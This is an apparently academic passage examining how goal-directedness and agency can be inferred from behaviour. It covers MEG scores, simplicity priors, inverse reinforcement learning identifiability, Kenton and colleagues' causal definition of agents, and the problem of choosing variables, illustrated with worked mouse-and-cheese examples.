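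Xu and Rivera prefer sparse rewards, which give a value to only a few of the possible moves between states, as a simple substitute for short descriptions. The modeller must then choose how sparse the rewards should be. Xu and Rivera also trained a program to tell optimal policies from random ones in random environments with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was how often a policy chose an action that left it in the same state. The program tended to rate policies as more goal-directed when they did this less, so it could give a lower rating to a guard whose goal is to stay at a post.

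A preference for short descriptions also can't pick out the right goal unless the modeller restricts how a system may pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) explains why by separating a reward from a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives another explanation that fits the same behaviour and is about equally complex. For example, a mouse that wants cheese and acts sensibly behaves just like a mouse that hates cheese and always chooses the action that least serves its preferences. Some absurd explanations are even among the simplest, such as a person who wants nothing and whose planner just produces their observed behaviour.

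### How should a system with a goal make mistakes?

MEG restricts the planner by assuming that worse mistakes are rarer. Under the ε-greedy model that Orseau and colleagues use, an agent is as likely to make a mistake at the edge of a cliff as in an open field.

The increasingly random policies that MacDermott and colleagues measured in CliffWorld were also ε-greedy. These were the policies' full scores with the goal at its normal size:

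| Random actions | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

The optimal policy for the one-square goal scores 37.8 with the environment's reward when it takes no random actions. Making one action in ten random removes 94% of that score. When the network searches for the best utility, the same change lowers the score by only about a quarter, from 34.3 to 26.1. MacDermott and colleagues say the scores fall because the policies become less optimal. That applies to both scores, so it doesn't explain why one falls so much more than the other.

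The model of mistakes is a plausible explanation, although MacDermott and colleagues did not test it. Suppose a mouse passes ten junctions with two exits each and takes the wrong exit 10% of the time at every junction. If every mistake reduces utility by 1, MEG is 10 × (0.693 − 0.325) = 3.68. If a mistake at one junction instead reduces utility by 20, and the mouse behaves as before, MEG falls to 1.27. If that mistake reduces utility by 100, MEG falls to 0.45. An ε-greedy model would give 3.68 in all three cases. A mouse that never made a mistake would score 6.93.

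The score falls because one value of β must cover every junction. A high β makes the mistake with the large penalty almost impossible, so the model fits badly each time the mouse makes it. A low β allows for that mistake but also predicts nearly random choices at the nine junctions with small penalties. When the large penalty is 100 units, the best β is only 0.027, which implies a 49% chance of a wrong turn at each of these nine junctions.

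When the utility function is known, MacDermott and colleagues' algorithm for MEG adjusts β until the model has the same expected utility as the system. Two policies in the same environment with the same expected utility therefore have the same MEG, however different their mistakes are. In CliffWorld, a random move near the top row can put the agent on squares worth −10, and the wind makes this more likely. A policy that acts optimally nine times in ten will still have a low score if a few such moves lose most of the reward it would otherwise gain over random behaviour.

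We can estimate the score an ε-greedy model would have given. Suppose the agent has four possible moves at each step, exactly one is best, and 10% of its moves are random. It then keeps about 69% of the maximum score if a random move is never the best one, and about 75% if it can be. Applied to 37.8, this gives a score of about 26 to 28, close to the 26.1 obtained with the network. The network could fit a utility function with no severe penalty for the cliff, and may have found one under which all mistakes lower utility by about the same amount.

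The agreement could still be a coincidence, because 26.1 is a lower bound and some steps may have more than one best move. A direct test would keep the policies fixed and recalculate MEG with a milder penalty for the cliff. If the explanation is right, the score at 10% random actions should rise well above 2.4.

The right model of mistakes depends on the system. A hiker is usually more careful near a drop, while a robot with a faulty motor may slip equally often everywhere. In this experiment, the researchers chose the mistakes without regard to how harmful they were, so MEG's model was wrong for these policies. A score of 2.4 therefore doesn't mean the policy had nearly stopped heading for the goal.

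The wrong model can also lead to the wrong goal, including in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a method that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates essentially no departure from that assumption. A method that assumes an action's probability is exponential in its value can use the wrong β and still correctly infer how the reward ranks all policies, but it tolerates no other error.

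The requirements are weaker if the aim is only to learn which policies are best. The results in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) imply that the exponential method can do this when the system takes every action sometimes and its best actions most often. An ε-greedy system with a small ε meets this condition, so the method could identify what the system would ideally do, but its estimate of how bad each mistake is might be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a very mild mismatch between the assumed and actual behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

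## Can more data remove the dependence on the prior?

More data usually removes the prior's influence on predictions of what a system will do, but it may never remove the prior's influence on conclusions about agency or goals, because different explanations can predict the same behaviour. If two hypotheses assign the same probability to every observation, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them at their prior value, however much data is collected.

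### How the prior fades from predictions

Suppose a system follows a rule d*, and the modeller's mixture of devices gives that rule prior weight w. The mixture's probability for the record is a sum that includes w · d*(y | x), and none of the other terms is negative. The mixture's probability is therefore at least w · d*(y | x), and taking logarithms gives

log₂(1/M_d(y | x)) − log₂(1/d*(y | x)) ≤ log₂(1/w)

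The left side is the excess loss, which is how many more bits the mixture loses than the true rule does in predicting the record. The limit applies to the whole record. If w is one in a million, the total excess loss is at most 20 bits, which over 100,000 actions averages at most 0.0002 bits per action.

This works only if the mixture contains the true rule. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider a universal prior, which gives some weight to every rule a computer program can express. A program ℓ bits long has weight 2^−ℓ, so the excess loss is at most the length of the program for the true rule.

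The length of a program depends on the language, which theorists call the reference machine. One machine can run another's programs using a compiler that translates them, so changing the machine changes the length of a rule's shortest description by at most a constant (the invariance theorem). If a rule takes 20 bits on one machine and the compiler takes 50, the rule takes at most 70 bits on the other. A 50-bit difference can matter over 60 actions but hardly matters over 100,000. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, the theory doesn't guarantee fewer than m errors.

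### A ceiling on the evidence for agency

A universal class of devices includes programs that can plan. One of them is what Orseau and colleagues call an interpreter for agents, a program that reads a utility function, works out the best actions and takes them. Suppose the interpreter is c bits long. For every agent with a goal of ℓ(u) bits, there is then a device of about ℓ(u) + c bits that behaves in exactly the same way. Adding up over all goals gives

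M_d(y | x) ≥ 2^−c · M_g(y | x)

The Bayes factor in favour of agents can therefore never exceed 2^c. If c is 10 and the two hypotheses have equal priors, the probability of agency can't rise above about 99.9%, even if the system pursues one goal flawlessly for a million steps.

The ceiling depends on the reference machine. If the machine has a built-in instruction for planning, c might be only 2 bits, and the probability of agency could never exceed 80%. If the modeller has to write the planner from scratch, c might be hundreds of bits, and the ceiling would have no practical effect. The gridworld calculation has no such ceiling, because its devices can't plan a route.

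Orseau and colleagues suggest raising the ceiling with a speed prior, which also penalises programs for their running time, for example by adding the logarithm of that time to the program's length. Suppose the interpreter compares all 4¹⁰ series of ten moves before each action. Over T actions this takes about T × 4¹⁰ steps, which adds 20 + log₂ T bits to its penalty. The ceiling rises from c bits to c + 20 + log₂ T, so the evidence for agency can keep growing, though each doubling of the record raises the ceiling by only one bit.

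But the agents' planning time is still not penalised, which causes the bias towards agency described earlier. Suppose a device follows a 30-bit rule and takes one step of computation per action, so that its penalty after T actions is 30 + log₂ T bits. Redescribing it as an agent whose goal is to follow that rule might add 5 bits to the rule, giving a penalty of 35 bits. After 32 actions, the agent description has the smaller penalty, although the device's behaviour has not changed. The stronger penalty on goals, 2^−2ℓ(u), raises the agent description's penalty to 70 bits. The device description then keeps the smaller penalty for about a trillion actions, but the penalty on a real agent's goal also doubles. Penalising the agents' planning time instead would remove the bias, but it would also bring back the original ceiling, because an agent and the device that imitates it would again differ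 by only about c bits.

### When the choice of machine matters permanently

Leike and Hutter show that the reference machine can have a lasting effect when a system acts on its predictions. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that has a universal prior over all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they construct a universal prior that gives a large weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally while AIXI follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once AIXI departs from it.

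As long as AIXI does nothing, its observations fit this environment as well as they fit the normal ones, so the environment keeps its large weight. AIXI could test it by acting once, but it expects to lose too much reward. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, Leike and Hutter can set the prior so that AIXI expects less than 0.01 from ever acting. It then keeps doing nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from inaction.

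The same problem affects the measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which averages a policy's reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Depending on the choice of reference machine, doing nothing can score almost as high as any policy can, and AIXI can score close to zero, even though it gets the highest possible score on the machine used to define it.

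Requiring short compilers to and from a standard machine would not always exclude such machines. The biased machine in this example needs only 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. A compiler in the other direction has to describe the policy, but that description is also short if the policy is to do nothing. The requirement also assumes that someone has already chosen the standard machine. Leike and Hutter describe Müller's (2010) attempt to avoid that choice by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but no stable set of weights exists.

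More exploration would make AIXI less dependent on the machine. It would also require actions that AIXI expects to be very costly.

### Rewards that behaviour can't distinguish

Inferring a goal is difficult even when everyone agrees that the system is an agent. In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives a number for each step, and the agent maximises the sum of these rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These always include a reward of zero everywhere.

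If we assume that the mouse sometimes makes mistakes, its behavior can rule out a reward of zero everywhere. Suppose it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value). With zero reward everywhere, it would move at random, so a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time must have some other reward. But *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that two kinds of ambiguity about the reward remain, even if the observer knows β and has unlimited data.

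One comes from potential shaping, which moves rewards between earlier and later steps. It replaces the reward R for going from state s to state s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ can give any number to each state, provided it gives 0 to states where the task ends. Suppose a mouse can eat a crumb worth 0.6 and stop, or walk through a one-way door and reach a piece of cheese on the next step. Its discount factor is 0.9. If Φ is 2 just behind the door and 0 elsewhere, these two rewards lead to the same behaviour:

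| Reward function | Crumb | Going through the door | Reaching the cheese | Total value of going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cheese | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Likes doors, dislikes cheese | 0.6 | 1.8 | −1 | 1.8 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

The mouse has the same reason to prefer the door in both cases, so no number of repetitions can show whether it likes cheese.

The other ambiguity arises when an action has several possible outcomes. Suppose a lever gives cheese half the time and nothing half the time. The lever is worth 0.5 whether the reward is 1 for cheese and 0 for nothing, or the reverse. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. The ambiguity disappears if the reward can depend only on the current state and action, not on the outcome.

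Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study that simpler kind of reward, for an agent whose action probabilities are exponential in their long-run value. They find that an observer can choose any value v(s) for each state and always construct a reward that fits the policy:

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

Here λ = 1/β measures how random the agent is, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. On a grid of 40 squares with four moves, the reward has 160 values. The policy has three independent probabilities per square, or 120 in total, so 40 reward values remain free.

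If the system makes no mistakes, the ambiguity is even greater, because any reward with the same best actions fits its behavior. Mistakes are useful evidence about goals, since how often the mouse makes a particular mistake indicates how much it loses by making it.

Skalse and colleagues point out that someone who only wants a good policy for the same environment can use any reward function that fits the data. The choice matters when the environment changes. If the lever starts giving cheese 90% of the time, it is worth 0.9 to a mouse that wants cheese and 0.1 to one that prefers getting nothing. Rewards of 10 for cheese and −9 for nothing would also have fitted the original behaviour, and would now make the lever worth 8.1. Skalse and colleagues prove that one can pick any expected reward for an action wherever its effects change, and some reward function that fits the old data will give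 it that value.

### When the planner is unknown too

The results so far assume that the observer knows how the system turns its reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption and prove that every reward function fits every policy under some planner. Suppose a person can go left or right, and always goes left. At least three explanations fit:

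| Reward for left | Reward for right | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Take the action with the highest reward |
| −1 | 1 | Take the action with the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | Go left whatever the rewards are |

The person who maximises R and the person who minimises −R act alike but need opposite help. An assistant that tossed a coin to decide which way to help would have an expected loss of 1 under either of the first two explanations, half the maximum of 2. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that no strategy can guarantee a loss below half the maximum if every reward remains possible.

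A simplicity prior can't reliably choose the intended explanation. The first two explanations are about equally complex, and the third can't be much more complex than either, for much the same reason that devices can imitate agents. A planner and a reward together generate the policy, so the shortest description of the policy can't be much longer than the shortest description of the pair. Adding "ignore the reward" turns the policy into a complete explanation and adds very little length. The goal of winning at Go looks much shorter than AlphaGo's weights partly because that comparison leaves out the length of the procedure that produces the weights.

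The intended explanation could also be much longer than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of a person would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate and for wine. This conjecture is more convincing when applied to people than to a simple simulated mouse. They also show that penalising running time doesn't solve the problem, because a planner that ignores the reward needs no extra computation.

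The result also depends on the reference machine. A language could express the intended planner and reward in a single symbol, which would make that explanation the simplest. But the designer of such a language would already have to know which planner and reward were the intended ones.

### What different environments can settle

Varying the environment helps more when the planner is known. Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), distinguish two sources of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity comes from rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it, which they consider superficial. Experimental ambiguity arises because the observer has seen too few environments. If the observer can choose the environments freely, the number needed to find the reward to accuracy ε grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states.

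This works in the door example because going through the door is equally valuable to a mouse that likes doors and one that wants cheese only when the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose we observe another mouse with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5. If it wants cheese, going through the door is worth 0.5, so it should prefer the crumb, which is worth 0.6. If it likes doors and dislikes cheese, going through is worth 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3, so it should prefer the door.

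Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, can identify the reward up to an added constant. The theorem has several conditions:

- Both agents have the same reward, and their action probabilities are exponential in long-run value, with a known λ.
- The observer knows both policies, both discount factors and the effects of every action in each environment.
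- The two cases are "value-distinguishing", which means roughly that a change in the values v(s) can't be hidden in both at once.

Starting the mouse from a different square doesn't meet the last condition, because each move still has the same effects. The assumption of a shared reward is partly testable, since the two policies may turn out to have no reward in common.

A small difference between the cases may not be enough in practice. Suppose β is 1 and the mice choose between the crumb and the door. With a discount factor of 0.5, a mouse that wants cheese chooses the door 48% of the time, and one that likes doors chooses it 67% of the time. That gap reaches twice its standard error in fewer than 30 trials. With a discount factor of 0.89, the figures are 57.2% and 57.7%, and reaching that threshold takes about 40,000 trials. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that if the equations linking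 the policies to the values are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward.

Some ambiguity remains even under ideal conditions. Cao and colleagues can determine the reward only up to an added constant, so behaviour doesn't show whether the mouse's rewards are mostly positive or mostly negative. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise finds that observing expert policies always leaves one degree of freedom. If the agents make no mistakes, the scale is also unknown. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) observed the agent in several well-chosen environments and could identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to scale and a constant.

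New environments don't help distinguish a maximiser of R from a minimiser of −R, because the two act alike in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which observation alone can't supply. They also consider looking inside the system. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her algorithm could reveal which is true, because one version calculates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. But the observer would have to know which of its variables stands for the cards and which for Bob in order to read it.

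## Does the choice of variables decide whether an agent is found?

An observer who measures behaviour from the outside also has to decide which variables matter. Suppose one mouse in the corridor always goes to the cheese and another always goes left. Whether MEG detects a goal in either mouse depends on the target variable.

### Two mice and two targets

If the target is getting the cheese, the first mouse scores the maximum of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The second scores 0, because it gets the cheese no more often than a random mouse would.

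Now suppose the target is the mouse's final position. A utility function that depends only on position favours the same end on every trial, so the model mouse goes left with a fixed probability q. With q = 1, the model predicts the second mouse perfectly, and that mouse scores 0.69. The first mouse goes left on half the trials, so the average log-probability of its moves is ½ ln q + ½ ln(1 − q). This is highest at q = ½, where the model does no better than a uniform guess, so MEG is 0.

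| Target | Mouse that goes to the cheese | Mouse that goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Final position | 0 | 0.69 |
| Final position and cheese location | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Some behaviour scores low with either target alone. Suppose a third mouse goes left whenever the cheese is on the left, but chooses at random when the cheese is on the right. It gets the cheese 75% of the time and goes left 75% of the time, so it scores 0.13 for each target. With position and cheese location together, it scores 0.35, because the model can then predict half the trials with certainty and the rest at chance.

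MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG may be misleadingly low if a system pursues something that nobody thought to measure. They recommend reading the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, so a score of 0 doesn't show that a system has no goal. They also point out that the targets may need to include things the system can't affect. For example, suppose a robot always goes to the end its instructions name, and the instructions name each end equally often. The robot scores 0 if the only target is its final position, but 0.69 if the targets also include the instruction.

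### When is a nearer target enough?

A modeller often doesn't know what a system ultimately wants, but can measure something that happens on the way. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about when this is safe. It uses d-separation, a test of whether a set of variables Z blocks every path between two others in a causal graph. A path can follow arrows in either direction. According to the definition that Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, give, Z blocks a path if the path contains either of these:

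- A chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, where B is in Z.
- A collider A → B ← C, where neither B nor anything downstream of B is in Z.

If Z d-separates the decision D from the target T, then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_Z(D)

In other words, the system is at least as goal-directed towards Z as towards T.

In the corridor, let S be the cheese's location, X the mouse's final position and T whether it gets the cheese. Two paths connect the mouse's move, D, to T: D → X → T and D ← S → T. Position alone doesn't meet the condition because it blocks only the first path, but position and cheese location together block both. By the theorem, each mouse therefore scores at least as high for the pair as for getting the cheese. The theorem gives no such guarantee for position alone. For example, the first mouse scores 0.69 for getting the cheese but 0 for position.

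The proof converts any utility function over T into one over Z:

U_Z(z) = Σ_t P(t | z) U_T(t)

If Z separates D from T, then P(t | z) is the same for every policy, so each policy has the same expected utility under the original and converted utility functions. The model can therefore make every prediction with Z as the target that it could make with T, and its best fit can't get worse. For position and cheese location, the converted function gives +1 when they match and −1 when they don't, which is equivalent to the goal of getting the cheese. The conversion fails for position alone because the probability of cheese given that the mouse ended up on the left depends on the policy. It is 1 for the first mouse and ½ for the second.

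MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an observer need not look arbitrarily far into the future, since an agent with a goal for next week must also appear goal-directed towards tomorrow. This holds only if tomorrow's variables include everything that connects the agent's decisions to next week. When they do, a low score for tomorrow rules out a high score for any later variable that they separate from the decisions. A high score for tomorrow does not guarantee a high score for later variables. For example, the second mouse scores 0.69 for position and cheese location, but 0 for the cheese.

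### Agents as systems that adapt

The second mouse's score of 0.69 for position could come from a desire to be at the left end or from a habit of moving left. An experimenter could test which by rebuilding the corridor so that moving left takes the mouse to the right end. Given time to learn, a mouse that wanted to be at the left end would start moving right, while a mouse with only the habit would keep moving left.

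Kenton and colleagues use this kind of test to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They contrast agents with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider. They argue that Orseau and colleagues' method might mistake such a system for an agent, because the method considers only what the system actually does.

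Their main example is a mouse on ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right without seeing the cheese. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7. The table below gives this chance for other values of p and q.

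| p (ends up on the chosen side) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A mouse that wants cheese and knows p and q will switch from right to left if only one of them changes, and will still go right if both change.

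The probabilities p and q and the mouse's decision rule are the mechanism variables in this example. Kenton and colleagues explain them by imagining that the mouse faces the same grid repeatedly and can adapt only by learning from earlier trials. The experimenter changes a mechanism variable on every trial and waits for the mouse to finish learning, but changes an ordinary variable, such as the mouse's position, on a single trial after the learning has finished, when the mouse can't adapt.

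Their procedure for finding agents has three steps:

1. Find the influences. The experimenter takes each pair of variables, including mechanisms, holds all the others fixed, changes one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. For the mouse on ice, this gives arrows from p and from q to the decision rule.
2. Find the terminal arrows, which point from something that the system values for its own sake. An arrow from one variable's mechanism to another's is terminal if it passes two tests. The response must persist when the first variable no longer affects anything else, and it must disappear when the second variable no longer affects anything else.
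3. Label the variables. A variable is a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow, and a utility if its mechanism sends one. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The arrow from q is terminal. It passes the first test because getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, and the second because a mouse whose choice no longer affected its position would have no reason to care where the cheese was. The arrow from p fails the first test because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if getting the cheese stopped depending on position. The procedure therefore finds one agent, which chooses a direction in order to get cheese and cares about its position only as a means to that end.

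Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct decisions and utilities under certain assumptions. Agents must always respond optimally, learn about every intervention on a mechanism, and break ties in a fixed order. Only decisions may respond in this way, and each agent must have its own utility. If a person and a robot assistant share a utility, the procedure combines them into a single agent.

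### Thermostats and trained policies

The procedure also explains the two earlier conclusions about the thermostat. Replacing the heater with a cooler doesn't change the thermostat's switching rule, so the procedure draws no arrow to the rule and finds no decision.

If the modeller includes the design process and makes the change before the design begins, the rule responds and the procedure finds an agent. The thermostat may be physically identical in both experiments, but only the second allows anything to adapt to the change.

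Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. Suppose a program learns to choose right on the icy grid, and its developers then freeze its policy. If the cheese moves so that q is 0.1, the frozen policy still chooses right and gets the cheese only 30% of the time. If the developers retrain the program, it will learn to choose left. The training process is therefore an agent under this definition, but the frozen policy generally is not. A frozen policy with memory could be an exception, since it might switch to left after several failures.

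MEG gives a different result here. With getting the cheese as the target, the frozen policy scores 0.69, because always choosing right is the only optimal policy when q is 0.9. The score is the same after the cheese moves, even though always choosing right is then the single worst policy, because MEG gives a policy the same score for pursuing a goal as for pursuing its opposite.

Kenton and colleagues' approach requires considering how a system came about, and they regard it as an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. A frozen policy that is judged not to be an agent can still pursue the goal it was trained for very well, as long as its actions have the effects they had in training.

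### What happens when variables are left out

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. In their example, a blueprint determines how a factory builds a thermometer, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct. Three modellers study this system with different lists of variables:

| Variables included | Decision | Utility | Role of the thermometer |
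|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness | A means to correct readings |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness | What someone decides |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer | What someone wants |

The thermometer's mechanism stands for different things in the first two models. When the blueprint is in the model, the mechanism is the rule that turns a blueprint into a thermometer. When the blueprint is missing, the mechanism is which thermometer gets built, and this would change if people measured temperature on another scale. Someone chose the blueprint, and in doing so also chose the thermometer. Kenton and colleagues therefore see no contradiction between the models and consider all three reasonable.

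In the mouse-on-ice example, if the modeller leaves out whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse's position no longer affects anything else in the model, but the mouse still responds to changes in the ice. The procedure then labels position as the utility, so the mouse appears to want to be on the right. This description is accurate only as long as the cheese is usually on the right. If the modeller leaves out position as well, only the mouse's choice remains, and the procedure finds no agent.

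An experimenter can detect a decision only if the model includes what the agent wants or a variable through which the decision affects it. That variable must matter enough to the agent to affect its behaviour, and the experimenter must be able to change the variable's mechanism in a way the agent can learn about. If the chosen variables don't meet these conditions, the experimenter can miss the agent completely, and even if they do, the experimenter can still infer the wrong goal.

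### One mouse, two drawings

The procedure finds an agent in the corridor only when the drawing includes mechanism variables. MacDermott and colleagues trace this conflict to the causal definition not specifying what makes a variable a mechanism. For example, the cheese's location can be an ordinary variable that the mouse observes. But it also determines which move gets the cheese, so we could instead call it a mechanism and treat the mouse's move as a response to a change in what its actions do.

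Kenton and colleagues could reply that, strictly speaking, the procedure gives no verdict on the drawing without mechanism variables. It requires each ordinary variable to have exactly one mechanism variable, and it stops with an error otherwise. The procedure then finds an agent in one drawing and gives no verdict on the other, which is a less serious conflict than if it had concluded that the other contains no agent.

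They could also reply that repeated trials give the label "mechanism" a meaning. In the corridor, the cheese changes sides between trials and the mouse sees it each time, so the cheese's location is an ordinary variable. The mechanisms are how often the cheese appears on each side, how the mouse's moves affect its position, and the rule the mouse uses to choose. Changing one of these on every trial would be a different experiment from moving the cheese once.

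Mechanism variables can also contain information that a plain graph lacks. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system that selects content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. According to an earlier analysis of its graph, the system had no incentive to change users' opinions. But if the developers trained the user model on past clicks, a change in how people react to content would change the predictions and therefore the system's policy. If they built the user model another way, the policy might not change. The plain graph is the same in both cases, and only the arrows between mechanisms distinguish them.

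These replies leave the modeller to decide how long a trial lasts. Kenton and colleagues show how the arrows between mechanisms arise in a program that repeatedly chooses an option and receives a reward. In the full graph, the first choice and its reward influence the program's rule for the second choice. If we remove the first choice and reward and merge the mechanisms of the two rounds, an arrow remains from the mechanism for rewards to the program's rule. This arrow summarises the learning from the choice and reward we removed.

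Suppose a mouse can't see the cheese, which stays on one side for a hundred runs before moving. The mouse repeats its last move if it found cheese and switches if it didn't. If each run is a separate trial, the mouse counts as an agent because it changes its choice after the cheese moves. If a trial consists of ten thousand runs, the mouse's policy is the rule "repeat after success, switch after failure", which stays the same when the cheese moves. To count as an agent on this timescale, the mouse would have to abandon the rule when it stopped working. The rule would stop working if the cheese changed sides after every run, because a mouse that followed it would miss the cheese every time after its first success.

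Both descriptions of this mouse are correct, and repeated trials can test each one. The label "mechanism" is therefore less arbitrary than the objection suggests, but it depends on the timescale the modeller chooses. A modeller who derives the arrows from theory instead of experiments must also choose what to assume about how the agents make decisions. Hammond and colleagues note that adding mechanism variables to a model of a game requires such assumptions. Someone who assumes that the mouse responds optimally has already assumed much of what the test for agency was meant to establish.

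MEG avoids the problem of labels, but it measures only how the system behaves in the situations it encounters. MacDermott and colleagues call this its main drawback. They suggest that measuring MEG after interventions might help distinguish true goals from those that merely fit the current behaviour, but leave this to future work.

### Are some variables better than others?

Philosophers of causation face a similar problem, because causal claims can also change with the variables. In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward (2015) accepts that many methods lead to different conclusions about the same system when researchers use different variables. He still assumes that some variables are better than others for causal analysis, and proposes criteria for choosing them. He works within interventionism, which explains causes by what would happen if someone changed them from outside.

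One possible criterion for choosing variables is that it should be clear what changing one involves. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses total cholesterol, which fails this test. In the standard example, one kind of cholesterol promotes heart disease and another prevents it. Two diets can therefore lower the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on the heart, depending on which kind they lower.

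A test for agency can have the same fault. Suppose the modeller includes a variable for how pleasant the left end of the corridor is. An experimenter could raise it by adding warm bedding or removing the smell of a cat, and a mouse might respond to one change but not the other. The test's result would then depend on how the experimenter raised the variable, which the model leaves out. Kenton and colleagues already advise modellers to use only variables that they know how to measure and change, and this advice covers mechanisms too. The advice is a reason to reject some models, but many others will still qualify.

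They also advise that the value of one variable should never logically rule out a value of another. A model of the corridor therefore shouldn't include all three of the cheese's location, whether the mouse moves left or right, and whether it moves towards or away from the cheese, because any two of these determine the third. But this advice doesn't determine which two to keep.

Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, studies the effect of replacing a set of variables with an equivalent set. He considers pairs of particles on a line that stay where they are unless someone moves them. Whether an action changes only one variable depends on which other variables are in the set. If the variables are the two positions, changing only the first means moving one particle and leaving the other alone. But if the variables are the first particle's position and the gap between the particles,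 changing only the first means moving both particles by the same amount. This matters for Kenton and colleagues' procedure because each of its experiments holds every other variable fixed.

The two corridor mice are another example. The first always goes towards the cheese, and the second always goes left. If we keep the cheese's location and describe moves as "left" or "right", the location affects what the first mouse does but not what the second does. If we describe moves as "towards" or "away", the location affects only the second mouse's action, because that mouse goes towards the cheese when it is on the left and away when it is on the right. A researcher who took a response to the cheese's location as the sign of agency would choose the first mouse with one description and the second with the other, although both descriptions contain the same information.

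MEG gives the same scores under both descriptions because, once the cheese's location is known, each move in one corresponds to exactly one move in the other. For the same reason, a mouse that would change its policy under one description would also change it under the other. Both measures are therefore more stable than simply testing whether the mouse responds to the cheese, at least for this change of variables.

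Eberhardt (2016) writes in *Green and grue causal variables* that Spirtes's work suggests no set of causal variables is the "correct" one. Eberhardt extends the result to linear models and examines how far the ability to intervene, or a preference for simpler causal systems, can help researchers choose between sets. Spirtes stresses that the wrong variables can make causal inference much harder, so two sets can be equivalent without being equally useful. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’* that the version of interventionism she examines has no effective constraints on variables, and so can't explain why high-level explanations are sometimes best.

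Another response is to make the definition independent of any particular list of variables. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) recounts that interventionists first defined causation relative to a set of variables, then removed this condition from the most general notion of cause, so that one thing causes another if it does so relative to at least one suitable set. The paper defends variable relativity.

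We could try the same change with agency, and count a system as an agent if it qualifies under at least one set of variables. This works fairly well with the causal definition. The mouse on ice remains an agent even if one modeller leaves out everything it cares about, because another modeller can include those things. The rock in the pipe still doesn't count, unless the model includes someone who chose the rock for its size. But the change would make MEG useless as a test of agency. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility function over its own actions, so even the mouse that always goes left from habit would count as an agent.

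## How does an agent's boundary depend on the model?

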